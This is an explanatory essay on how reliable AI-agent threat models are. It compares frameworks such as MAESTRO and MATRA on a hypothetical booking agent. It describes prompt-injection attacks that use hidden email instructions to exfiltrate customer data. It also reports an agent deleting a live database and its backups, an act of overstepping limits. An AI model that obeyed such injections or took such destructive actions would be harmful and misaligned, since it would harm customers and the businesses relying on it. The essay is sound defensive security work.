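# How reliable qualitative threat modelling of AI agents is, and what analyst expertise contributes

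## Threat models for AI agents and the judgements they require

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find out what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. By 1999, Microsoft was recommending that its product teams do this at the design stage, when flaws are still easy to fix. The resulting threat model is a written account of the system, the threats to it, the seriousness of each threat and the planned response. A qualitative threat model describes threats in words and rates them on scales such as low, moderate and high. The analyst who builds the threat model, a person or lately a language model, supplies both the words and the ratings.

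Teams now apply threat modelling to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools such as email, a shell or a database. They use the threat model to decide what an agent may access and which controls are worth paying for. It therefore matters how much the threat model depends on who wrote it rather than on the system.

### Four questions and a running example

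The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether the team did a good enough job. An analyst usually answers the first question with a drawing of the system and the second with a list of threats. For each threat, the team then chooses whether to reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The last question is about the threat modelling itself and is the hardest to answer. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers to ask whether the team did a good job, partly because "good enough" is hard to assess.

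Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) applied *MATRA*, their framework for modelling threats to agents, to a hypothetical deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A solo developer runs a small online booking platform and keeps OpenClaw on a workstation as an assistant. The developer uses the messaging app Telegram to ask it to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or deploy a fix. The agent also reads and answers customers' support messages through an email plugin. It can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and keep a long-term memory. It queries the live booking database from the shell, and its workspace contains the database credentials. It does all this without asking anyone to confirm. OpenClaw can confine shell commands to a sandbox, an isolated container with no network access, but this is off by default.

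Analysts commonly describe such a system with a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, lists the diagram's parts as processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. It adds trust boundaries, which are lines where data or commands pass between parts trusted to different degrees.

A simplified model of the booking deployment has three processes, three data stores and five outside parties. The gateway passes everything between the messaging channels, the language model and the tools; the tool engine runs shell commands and file operations; and the browser fetches web pages. The data stores are the workspace files, the agent's memory and the booking database. The outside parties are the developer, the customers, the websites the agent visits, the company that hosts the language model, and the booking platform's own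 programs, which serve web pages, process payments and produce reports from the booking database.

Ten data flows join these parts, counting traffic in both directions as one flow. Six connect the gateway to the developer, the customers, the model's host, the tool engine, the browser and the memory. The other four connect the tool engine to the workspace and the database, the browser to the websites, and the booking platform to the database.

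One obvious trust boundary separates customers' email and web pages from the gateway, since anybody can write to a support address. Another separates the workstation from the company that hosts the model, and a third surrounds the database, which paying customers depend on. Turning on the sandbox adds a boundary around the tool engine but leaves the browser and the tool that sends messages outside it.

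### Six categories of threat

STRIDE is the best-known prompt for the question of what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out its six categories for Microsoft in *The threats to our products*. Each category has a plausible instance in the booking deployment. The entries for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service follow scenarios that Van hamme and colleagues describe.

| Category | Meaning | In the booking deployment |
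|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An outsider writes to support under a customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | The agent alters booking or invoice records on an outsider's instruction |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can trace | The database log shows only shared credentials, so nobody can prove who prompted a change |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Customer records leave by email, or inside the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically |
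| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A query that pairs every booking with every other booking exhausts the database |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer entitled only to send email makes the agent run shell commands |

Hernan and colleagues specify which threat categories apply to each type of element in the diagram. All six apply to processes. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. The drawing above therefore has 67 combinations of element and category to check: 18 for the processes, 9 for the stores, 30 for the flows and 10 for the outside parties. This total depends on how the analyst draws the system, even though the procedure looks mechanical. The browser and gateway run on the same machine, so an analyst could fairly treat the browser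 as part of the gateway, which would leave 58 combinations to check for the same system.

The STRIDE categories also overlap. Microsoft's 2007 post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that they do so heavily, since someone who gains extra privileges can often tamper with data as well. For example, a customer whose email makes the agent cancel a rival's booking has both gained privileges and tampered with data. Hernan and colleagues met the same ambiguity in their worked example and advised readers not to worry much about terminology. That advice is sensible for a team fixing a product, but it makes two analysts' lists harder to compare later.

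### What changes when the system is an agent

Conventional software keeps data, such as a customer's email, separate from the program's instructions. The largest change with AI agents is that a language model receives both in one stream. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Programmers fixed SQL injection, in which typed input runs as a database command, by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for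 prompt injection and that designers should limit what a misled system can do.

In the booking deployment, a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment, perhaps in zero-width characters. The agent opens the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out within a single turn. Blocking customer email isn't a workable defence because the agent's job is to read it.

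The measured success rate of such attacks depends a good deal on the test. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in material that agents read, reports that on average 19.6% of attack runs were compromised when a language model judged them and 15.4% under a rule-based check. The attacker's aim matters even more. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that pursue a fixed target with attacks that keep most of a legitimate answer and change one thing, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, the fixed-target attacks succeeded on 3.2% of samples and the attacks seeking a subtly wrong answer on 36.7%, with three attempts allowed in each case. An analyst who looked up only the lower figure would think the booking agent fairly safe, even though a support reply with the wrong refund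 deadline is the kind of subtle error that the second group of attacks sought.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome, whether repeated attempts all succeed or all fail, from consistency of path, whether the agent takes similar actions each time, either of which can be poor. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study of question-answering agents that recorded between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct action sequences in ten runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. These tests measured ordinary competence, not security, but they still give an analyst reason to distrust a single trial in which the booking agent ignored a malicious email.

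Finally, an agent can do serious damage without an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues imagine the developer asking the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices and the payment program starts issuing refunds.

Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. According to its founder, as relayed in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with one call to the company's cloud provider. The agent was trying to fix a credential problem it had met during routine work in a test environment. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the provider later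 recovered the data and made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

Threat modelling covered accidents before AI agents existed. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect, and they counted data corruption by faulty code as tampering. Agents make accidents easier to cause, because a routine request, a plausible mistake and broad permissions are enough. Huang (2025) argues in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE needs substantial additions before it is adequate for agents, because it does not address their unpredictable decisions or the interaction of several agents. The booking example supports a narrower criticism. All six STRIDE categories fit the example, but they name kinds of harm, so the analyst still has to think of the causes, such as a hidden line in an attachment or a missing condition in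 a command.

### Where the analyst must judge

Analysts rely on judgement at five points in threat modelling: when they set the scope and boundaries of the system, choose which attackers to consider, select and word the threats, rate likelihood and impact, and decide when to stop.

**Scope and boundaries.** Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective of all" the parts of a diagram, and Shostack points out that every threat model takes somebody's perspective. In the booking deployment, the assessed risk of a data leak depends on where the analyst draws the sandbox boundary. An analyst who puts all the tools inside the sandbox will conclude that cutting off its network access stops customer records from leaking. Van hamme and colleagues put the message tool outside, where OpenClaw runs it, and found that cutting off the sandbox's network access did not reduce the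 risk, because the agent could still email the records out.

**Choice of attackers.** Van hamme and colleagues kept four sources of threat: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident. They left out any source without a credible motive and a realistic way in. Suppliers are on the general list they chose from, but not among the four. Another analyst might well include suppliers, since the email plugin is a community extension whose author could slip harmful code into an update. This would add a family of threats that the published model lacks.

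**Which threats to list, and how to word them.** The published model lists nine scenarios of harm. In one, the agent sends unauthorised messages to customers, and in another, customers fall for fraudulent messages sent by the agent. A second analyst could reasonably merge the two. The model does not explicitly list outright deletion of the database, which is what happened to PocketOS. An analyst could file it under corrupted records or disruption of the platform, or make it a tenth scenario. Hernan and colleagues warn that an unaided threat model contains only what its author happens to remember that day, and they show how easily even experienced people miss a simple attack such as sending a valid message twice. Catalogues of known threats help, but somebody must still decide which entries apply.

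**Likelihood and impact.** For the mistaken cancellation, Van hamme and colleagues rated the chance of a harmful error by the language model as Moderate. They acknowledge that their likelihood ratings rest on expert judgement and suggest that test results or operational logs could improve them. Their impact ratings are no more objective. Accidental corruption of the database gets a Moderate rating and deliberate corruption a High one, although either might harm the booking platform equally.

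Methods differ even in how they use the two ratings. MATRA multiplies them, as risk assessments commonly do. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to set priorities by impact alone, because a one-in-a-million failure can occur thousands of times a day in a product with a huge number of users. This argument is weaker for an assistant used by one developer, which may never have a million interactions.

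Analysts must judge when to stop. Hernan and colleagues tell them to repeat the process until they are "comfortable with any remaining threats", so the stopping point depends as much on the analyst's temperament as on the evidence. Van hamme and colleagues show that combining a list of permitted email recipients with a filter on the agent's outgoing text reduces the risk of leaked customer records to Moderate, but the likelihood of a successful injection stays High. One analyst would stop there, and another would go on to ask what else an injected instruction could achieve, or whether the agent should read customer email at all while it can reach the live database.

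### The question of likeness and correctness

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by practitioners, recommends a systematic approach for "thoroughness and reproducibility". It also says that no single ideal view of a system exists and that different representations reveal different problems. This second position can conflict with the aim of reproducibility, because it implies that some disagreement between analysts is useful.

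Suppose two competent analysts worked separately from the same documents to produce threat models of the booking agent. Measures of agreement can show how alike the two models are, but not whether they are right. If both analysts drew the sandbox around all the tools, they would agree, wrongly, that it protects the customer records. If only one of them included the plugin's author, they would disagree, and the longer list might be the better one.

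## How four frameworks for agents use the analyst's judgement

A framework, meaning a published procedure for building threat models, should make two such analysts' threat models more similar. MAESTRO, the OWASP taxonomy, ATFAA and MATRA all address AI agents, and each helps determine some of the five decisions that an analyst otherwise makes alone. A framework can fix a decision, so that everyone who follows the procedure gets the same answer. It can also guide the decision with a list or scale from which the analyst picks, or leave it open.

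### Four frameworks with shared roots

Huang published MAESTRO in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: the language model, the data, the software framework that runs the agent, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and an "ecosystem" of users, other agents and outside services. The analyst sorts the system's parts into these layers, goes through a list of threats for each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, and rates their likelihood and impact. An online playbook has since expanded Huang's six steps into ten phases.

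OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software flaws, published *Agentic AI* (2025), a taxonomy of threats to agents with attack scenarios and suggested controls. OWASP deliberately followed no threat modelling method, partly because it thinks methods can deter newcomers, and it advises each team to choose one that suits its organisation. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to systems in which several agents work together.

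*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), which lists nine threats in five domains: the agent's reasoning, its memory, its actions, the trust between agents and people, and human oversight. For example, in one of the two oversight threats, an attacker floods human reviewers with trivial alerts so that they miss a serious one.

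MATRA, which Van hamme and colleagues applied to the booking deployment, begins with what the business could lose. The analyst lists the system's assets, asks the owner how much harm the loss or corruption of each would do, and then works out how that loss or corruption could happen.

These frameworks borrow from one another. MAESTRO's *Overview* names OWASP's multi-agent guide as the basis of the playbook. Narajala and Narayan drew on both MAESTRO and OWASP, and Van hamme and colleagues refer the analyst to OWASP's lists, among others, for attack techniques. If two teams using different frameworks find the same threats, their agreement may come partly from the common source, and both teams may also miss threats that the source omits.

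### Drawing the system and choosing attackers

MAESTRO gives every analyst the same layers, but the analyst decides what goes in each one. In the booking deployment, the email plugin could go in layer 3 with the agent's tools or in layer 7 with third-party services. The choice matters little here, because the checklists in the MAESTRO playbook mention compromised plugins under one layer and supply-chain risk under the other. An analyst would be more likely to overlook the risks to a component that fits only one checklist.

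OWASP offers reference drawings of a single agent and of several agents working together. Other guides cover general threats to applications, programming interfaces and language models, so the analyst must decide how many of those guides to consult. ATFAA has no procedure for drawing the system. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that they assume a common design, with a language model for reasoning, a separate memory and tools reached through programming interfaces. They also acknowledge that ATFAA may miss threats to unusual agents. MATRA requires a data flow diagram built from documents, source code and settings, but the analyst still draws the trust boundaries.

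The MAESTRO playbook lists five types of attacker: outside attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, state-sponsored groups and automated threats. The analyst marks each as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant, and gives a reason. None of the five covers accidents. MATRA's list, adapted from the US standards agency NIST, does include them, and Van hamme and colleagues say that an analyst should always keep them when an agent can use tools autonomously. The frameworks fix few other decisions about attackers. ATFAA has no step for choosing attackers, and OWASP leaves the choice to whichever method the team adopts.

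### Listing the threats

Huang lists 50 threats within the seven layers and five more that span layers. Thirteen of the 50 concern the ecosystem, including some that hardly matter to one developer with one assistant, such as manipulated marketplace ratings and agent pricing. The layer lists omit prompt injection, although Huang later mentions it as a threat to conversational agents. They also omit the case where an agent writes a wrong command, as in the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings.

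The MAESTRO playbook fills both gaps. Its checklist for the language model includes prompt injection and hallucination (plausible but false output). It also describes seven chains of events that cross layers, such as a hallucination that enters the agent's stored knowledge and later causes it to misuse a tool. According to the playbook's inventory, the catalogue takes 15 threats from OWASP and adds 32 new ones. Two analysts who both follow MAESTRO could therefore start from quite different lists, depending on which document they use.

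Catalogues also change. OWASP (2025) revised its agentic taxonomy in December 2025 to match a new list of the ten leading risks for agentic applications. A team comparing its threat model with last year's needs to know which version each analyst used, or it may mistake a change in the catalogue for a change in the system.

ATFAA has a fixed list of nine threats. Narajala and Narayan gave priority to threats that are specific to agents or much worse in them, have serious consequences for a business, and lack well-established defences. They then showed a draft to seven security researchers and AI practitioners, who commented on the categories, the feasibility of the attacks and their relevance to real deployments. This review is a useful check on the threats listed, but it is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the reviewers were responding to a prepared list. The paper does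 not report whether they first made lists of their own or how often they disagreed.

Each of the nine threats in ATFAA describes something an attacker does, so the mistaken cancellation has no obvious place there. MATRA reaches it by having the analyst consider the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each of the booking deployment's seven assets, which makes 21 combinations. One is "integrity of the booking database", so the analyst has to ask about corrupted records whether or not anybody has thought of an attack. The analyst must still work out how the corruption could happen. Van hamme and colleagues admit that how complete this part is depends on the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted.

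### Rating likelihood and impact

The OWASP taxonomy leaves ratings to the team's chosen method, though OWASP also has a separate scoring standard for AI vulnerabilities. ATFAA instead supplies a likelihood, an impact and a difficulty of detection for every threat. Analysts who copy these ratings will agree, but the ratings describe business agents in general. ATFAA's closest match for the query that exhausts the booking database is the manipulation of computing resources, which has a Medium impact, but Van hamme and colleagues rated such an outage High because the whole booking platform shares the database.

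ATFAA's ratings also do little to set priorities, because seven of the nine threats have a likelihood of High or above and eight have an impact of Severe or Critical. Two ratings are not on the paper's scales. One likelihood is "Very High", although the scale stops at High, and one detection difficulty is "Severe", although the levels run from Low to Extreme. Narajala and Narayan do not mention asking the panel to rate anything. They describe the framework as mainly theoretical and call for tests against working agents and for quantitative measures of risk.

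Huang tells the analyst to use a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood and impact into a single rating, but the article does not set one out. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* sets one out for the playbook and describes four levels of severity and four of likelihood, with examples. One example of High severity is an agent that posts incorrect entries in a company's accounts, which is similar to the mistaken cancellation.

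The likelihood levels are much harder to apply to that case, because they describe attackers. "Unlikely" means that an attack needs great skill and several failed controls, while "Likely" means that a moderately skilled attacker has a straightforward path. There is no attacker when the booking agent leaves out a condition, so an analyst has to guess which level corresponds to the mistake. That guess changes the risk rating. At High severity, "Unlikely" produces a Medium risk, which the team should address within the quarter, "Possible" produces a High risk, and "Likely" produces a Critical risk, for which the team should block the deployment until it has fixed the problem.

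### Deciding when to stop

MAESTRO's *Quickstart* gives the analyst 30 minutes, including ten to find threats. The analyst chooses 10 to 15 threats from a checklist of 27, and the guide warns that the result is "not a complete threat model". The full playbook is open-ended, but its checklists show what remains to be considered, and it sets deadlines for action according to risk band. The other three frameworks have no comparable stopping rule. For example, MATRA shows how far a control lowers the risk but leaves the team to decide whether a Moderate risk is acceptable.

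| Decision | MAESTRO | OWASP taxonomy | ATFAA | MATRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and boundaries | Guided by seven layers | Guided by reference drawings | Open | Guided by a data flow diagram |
| Attackers | Guided by five types in the playbook | Open | Open | Guided by a list; accidents fixed for autonomous agents |
| Threats | Guided by lists for each layer | Guided by a catalogue | Fixed at nine | Guided by assets, attack trees and catalogues |
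| Likelihood and impact | Guided by described levels; matrix fixed in the playbook | Open | Fixed in advance | Guided by scales; rules for combining them fixed |
| When to stop | Guided by checklists, or by the clock in the short version | Open | Open | Open |

### Scores in a study of a network-monitoring agent

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor network traffic. Their paper, *Securing Agentic AI*, has the same title as Narajala and Narayan's. They scored each of ten threats by multiplying ratings for likelihood, impact and exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could carry out the threat. Each rating runs from 1 (Low) to 3 (High), so the highest possible score is 27. The playbook instead combines severity and likelihood in a matrix, so two teams could both report MAESTRO scores and have no way to compare them.

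Zambare and colleagues rated each threat by how far it could disrupt the agent's memory, reasoning or use of tools, and by how it might spread between layers. They mention no other raters, and they don't report separate ratings by the three authors or any measure of agreement, so a reader cannot tell whether another analyst would have given similar scores.

The results separate the threats only weakly. Nine of the ten have High impact, and none has Low likelihood. Zambare and colleagues give a score of 9 as an example of high priority when they explain their formula. The lowest score in their results is 9, so all ten threats are high priority by that standard.

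The researchers did test two of the threats on the working agent. The first was resource exhaustion, which had the top score of 27. They replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack, and the interval between dashboard updates rose from 7–8 seconds to more than 13. In the second test, they added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded network traffic for much longer than it needed to, which slowed its analysis.

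The second test's result seems to conflict with the score for the threat it examined, the poisoning of stored knowledge. That threat received a 9, one of the two lowest scores, because its exploitability was rated Low. Yet Zambare and colleagues conclude from the test that a "low-effort, high-impact attack" is possible. With High exploitability, the threat would score 27 and tie for first place. The Low rating may still be right, because the researchers edited the file directly. A real attacker would first have to gain access to it, and the test did not measure how hard that is.

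The paper also assigns every threat to a main layer twice, and the two assignments differ for four of the ten threats. For example, supply-chain compromise is under security and compliance in one table and under data operations in another. This could be an editing slip, but it affects where a team would look for a remedy, because the paper recommends controls for each layer. The paper lists limitations of the prototype, such as testing on a single node, but no limitations of the scores.

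### MATRA's calculation for the mistaken cancellation

Van hamme and colleagues explain MATRA's scoring in enough detail for a reader to repeat it. The analyst draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a harmful outcome into the steps that would cause it. The outcome is at the top, the objectives that must all be achieved for it to happen are below it, and the possible routes to each objective are below that objective.

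For a route that an attacker would use, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill required. The malicious customer has Low capability, so the "capability fit" is High for a route that needs little skill, Moderate for one that needs moderate skill and Low for one that needs a lot. Next, the analyst rates the residual likelihood, the chance that the route works despite existing controls. This is High if no control applies.

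A table combines the two ratings. Two equal ratings keep their value, High and Moderate make High, High and Low make Moderate, and Moderate and Low make Low. Each objective then takes the rating of its most likely route, since an attacker will prefer the easiest one. The scenario takes the rating of its least likely objective, since every objective must succeed. With Low, Moderate and High counted as 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is:

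Risk = impact × the lowest objective rating, where each objective's rating is that of its highest route.

A result of 1 is Very Low, 2 is Low, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 6 is High and 9 is Very High.

The mistaken cancellation, scenario IS8 in the published model, has two objectives, though no attacker pursues them. The language model must write a wrong command, and the command must change the data. An inherent likelihood replaces capability fit, and here it is the Moderate chance that the language model makes a harmful error. Van hamme and colleagues rated the second objective High because the agent has unrestricted write access to the database. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate, or 2. Impact is High, or 3, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6, which is High.

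Suppose that other analysts accept the same tree and the same rating for write access, but disagree about the model's error or the impact. They would get these results:

| Likelihood of a harmful model error | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |
| Moderate | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| High | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |

If impact stays at High, changing only the judgement about how often the model errs moves the risk from 3 to 6 to 9. Lowering impact by one step while that judgement stays at Moderate reduces the risk from 6 to 4. A disagreement about the other objective may not change the risk. For example, an analyst who rated write access Moderate instead of High would still get 6, because the lower of the two objectives' ratings would still be Moderate.

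The paper gives grounds for more than one answer. Van hamme and colleagues used the High impact rating for deliberate corruption for IS8, because MATRA gives a scenario the highest impact found for any source of threat. An analyst who treated IS8 as an accident and used the Moderate rating for accidental corruption would get 4.

The likelihood is ambiguous too. Under the general instructions, the analyst combines inherent and residual likelihood using the table, where Moderate and High give High. In IS8, however, Van hamme and colleagues cap the result at the inherent likelihood, so it stays Moderate. An analyst who applied the table literally and kept the High impact would get 9. Analysts who agree about how the agent behaves could therefore answer 4, 6 or 9, each with some basis in the paper.

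The score also affects which controls look worthwhile. Van hamme and colleagues calculate that giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the second objective to Low and the risk to 3. The result is the same however the analyst rates the model's error, which is a strong argument for the control. But an analyst who had rated the error Low would have started at 3 and would see no improvement. Read-only access would also stop the agent from cancelling bookings when the developer asked it to, so that analyst might reasonably reject the control, while a colleague who had started at 9 would insist on it.

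### The effect of a missing route

In scenario IS6, a customer steals customer records through a malicious support email. To do this, the customer must manipulate the language model and get the data out. Both objectives are initially High, as is the impact, so the risk is 9. The sandbox blocks only the shell's network access. Email and the image that Telegram loads automatically are still High as routes for getting the data out, so that objective stays High and the risk stays 9.

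If an analyst had listed only the shell as a way to get the records out, the only known route would be Low with the sandbox on. The objective and the scenario would then become Low too, and the risk would fall to 3. Van hamme and colleagues reach that score only by restricting email recipients and filtering the agent's output. The analyst would report the sandboxed agent to be as safe as one with those controls, although a customer could still steal the records.

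The figure of 3 follows the paper's practice of rating a blocked route Low. But if the route needs little skill, its capability fit is High, and the combination table gives Moderate for High and Low. The mistaken score would then be 6, which is still one band below the correct score.

MATRA uses only the highest-scoring route, so an analyst who overlooked either email or the automatically loaded image, but not both, would still reach 9. The method tolerates an incomplete list as long as it includes one of the easiest routes. It fails when the analyst overlooks all of them because they share a feature the analyst did not know about. Email and the image share such a feature, since both run outside the sandbox.

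MAESTRO's playbook is exposed to the same error. It calculates effective risk by multiplying a threat's risk level (1 to 4) by one minus the "implementation status" of its controls (0 for none, 0.5 for partial, 1 for full). If the leak is Critical, or 4, an analyst who thinks the sandbox covers every route would calculate an effective risk of 0. An analyst who knows it covers only the shell should count it as partial under the playbook's rules and get 2. The playbook calls its formula a starting point and "not a definitive risk rating", and it asks analysts to judge the remaining risk separately.

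### Coarse scales and recorded ratings

Van hamme and colleagues argue that MATRA limits the subjectivity of its likelihood ratings by using deliberately coarse scales and having the analyst record a rating at each node of the tree, where a reviewer can check it.

Recording the ratings helps analysts find the source of a disagreement. If one analyst reports IS8 as Moderate and another as Very High, they might find by comparing their trees that they differ only on how often the model writes a harmful command. They can then debate that rating or test it. Analysts can also use the recorded ratings to find disagreements that don't show up in the final score. For example, two analysts could both report a risk of 6 when one rated the likelihood Moderate and the impact High, and the other rated the likelihood High and the impact Moderate.

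Because the scales are coarse, analysts who disagree about an input can also sometimes reach the same final rating. Suppose two analysts differ over whether hiding an instruction in an email attachment takes Low or Moderate skill. One rates the customer's capability fit High and the other rates it Moderate, but with no effective control in place, both rate the route High.

MATRA's last stage lacks this protection. Its final matrix has nine cells and twelve ways to move one step along either scale, each of which changes the result by exactly one band. A one-step disagreement about the scenario's overall likelihood or its impact always changes the final rating, unless a disagreement in the opposite direction cancels it. The matrix in MAESTRO's playbook is less sensitive, since 15 of its 24 single steps change the band, but this is partly because it rates five of its sixteen cells Critical.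 A coarse scale limits how many steps apart two analysts can be but makes each step larger.

In the booking example, eight of the nine scenarios have High impact, so the order of priority among those eight depends entirely on likelihood. MATRA describes its three levels of impact in words but gives no threshold for how often a model must err for the likelihood to count as Moderate. Analysts would have to agree on thresholds before they could use test results or operational logs to settle a disagreement, because one analyst might rate three wrong commands in a hundred trials as Low and another might rate them as High.

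Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that taking the lowest of the highest ratings may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact, and that a second view, which considers all feasible routes, only partly corrects this. They note that they have applied MATRA to a single agent, not to several agents that communicate, and that they did not cover threats specific to privacy. They argue that the tree at least makes gaps easy to locate, since a team can trace a newly discovered technique to the objectives and scenarios it affects. That helps a team update its threat model after somebody has identified the technique. It would not have helped the analyst who listed only the shell, because a reviewer can check each recorded rating and find nothing wrong.

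## What reliability means for a threat model and how it is measured

If a reviewer approved the threat model that listed only the shell, it would be reliable in the sense that two people accepted it, but not valid, because it doesn't match the system.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, validity and coverage

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines reproducibility as the ability of different experts to produce the same results from the same data. It defines repeatability as the ability to repeat an assessment later, consistently with earlier ones, so that an organisation can see trends. The simplest test of repeatability is to have one analyst model the same system twice, and the simplest test of reproducibility is to have two analysts model it separately.

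Poor repeatability makes good reproducibility unlikely, because when an analyst's own ratings change from month to month, a colleague has no stable ratings to match. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) applies this reasoning to forensic examiners, concluding that their repeatability is unsatisfactory and that their reproducibility must therefore be too.

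The condition "from the same data" matters a good deal in practice. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) had panels of language models rate 40 capabilities of publicly released agents, such as a limit on how long the agent can run, and converted the ratings into an overall level. When a second panel saw the same evidence, the level matched for 27 of 30 releases. In a comparison where most panels also saw a different selection of files, it matched for only 11 of 22. The panels assessed engineering quality and did not produce threat models, but two analysts who read different documents about the booking agent could disagree for the same reason.

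Validity is how well a threat model matches the system's actual threats and risks. Coverage, the share of relevant threats that the threat model contains, is one part of validity. A threat model with full coverage could still be invalid if it rates threats wrongly or includes impossible ones.

Suppose two analysts of the booking agent use only Huang's original layer lists, which omit prompt injection. They might produce identical threat lists that omit the malicious support email. Their work would be reproducible but have poor coverage. Now suppose one analyst lists only the Telegram image leak and another lists only a harmful update to the email plugin. Their lists don't overlap, but both threats are real, and the combined list covers more than either.

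Two analysts who list different threats can both be right. But if one rates a threat Moderate and the other rates the same threat High, either at least one of them is wrong or the scale is too vague to settle the matter. NIST warns that experts who rely on their own experience can produce significantly different ratings unless each level has a very clear definition or meaningful examples.

### Comparing lists of threats

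Researchers who have a list of a system's real threats can calculate two measures for an analyst's list:

Precision = real threats on the analyst's list ÷ all threats on the analyst's list

Recall = real threats on the analyst's list ÷ all real threats to the system

Recall is the same as coverage. If a system has 18 real threats and an analyst lists 12 threats, 9 of which are real, then precision is 9/12 = 0.75 and recall is 9/18 = 0.5.

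Someone has to decide which threats are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) calls this a significant challenge and cites earlier measurements in which it caused detours and slowed analysts down. Measuring recall also requires a complete list of real threats, which nobody has, so researchers use a list compiled by experts. Missing a threat that the experts also missed therefore doesn't lower an analyst's recall, and finding it may lower their precision.

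Precision can also depend on who takes part. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams of master's students who applied STRIDE to each element of a diagram with teams who applied it to each interaction between elements. The interaction teams had better precision and productivity, but in the original experiment the element teams did better on both. A precision score from one group of analysts is therefore weak evidence of how precise another group would be with the same method.

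Overlap requires no reference list:

Overlap = threats on both lists ÷ threats on at least one list

If one analyst finds 20 threats and another finds 15, with 10 in common, together they have found 25 different threats and the overlap is 10/25 = 0.4. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, call this "any-2 agreement". When there are more than two people, researchers average it over every pair. Hertzum and Jacobsen devised it for studies of usability testing, in which evaluators look for problems in a product's interface. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven such studies, found that people using the same method on the same interface detected markedly different sets of problems.

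Overlap falls when one list is longer than the other, even if the analysts never contradict each other. In the example, it could not exceed 15/20 = 0.75, even if the first analyst had found everything the second did. Lewis and Sauro also point out that nobody has published a standard error for overlap, so researchers have no ready-made way to judge how much the figure might change with different analysts.

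The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many threats both analysts missed. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations: they mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For threats, the formula is:

Estimated total = threats on the first list × threats on the second list ÷ threats on both

This gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The first analyst found 10 of the second analyst's 15 threats, or two thirds. If the first analyst also found two thirds of all threats, then those 20 threats imply a total of 30. The two analysts found 25 different threats together, so about five remain to be found.

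The estimate is sound only if the second analyst is equally likely to find a threat whether or not the first found it. A shared catalogue breaks this condition because it leads both analysts to the same threats. Suppose the lists still contained 20 and 15 threats, but the catalogue raised the number in common from 10 to 14. The estimated total would fall to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21.4. The analysts would have found 21 different threats, so they would seem to have found nearly everything, even though the extra overlap came from the catalogue. Threats that are easy to spot also raise the overlap and lower the estimate, because both analysts tend to find them.

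The estimate can also be too high. An expert on databases and an expert on language models may look for different things, so fewer threats appear on both lists and the estimate rises. The formula also counts every listed threat as real, so a few implausible entries on each list raise the estimate too.

### Deciding which threats are the same

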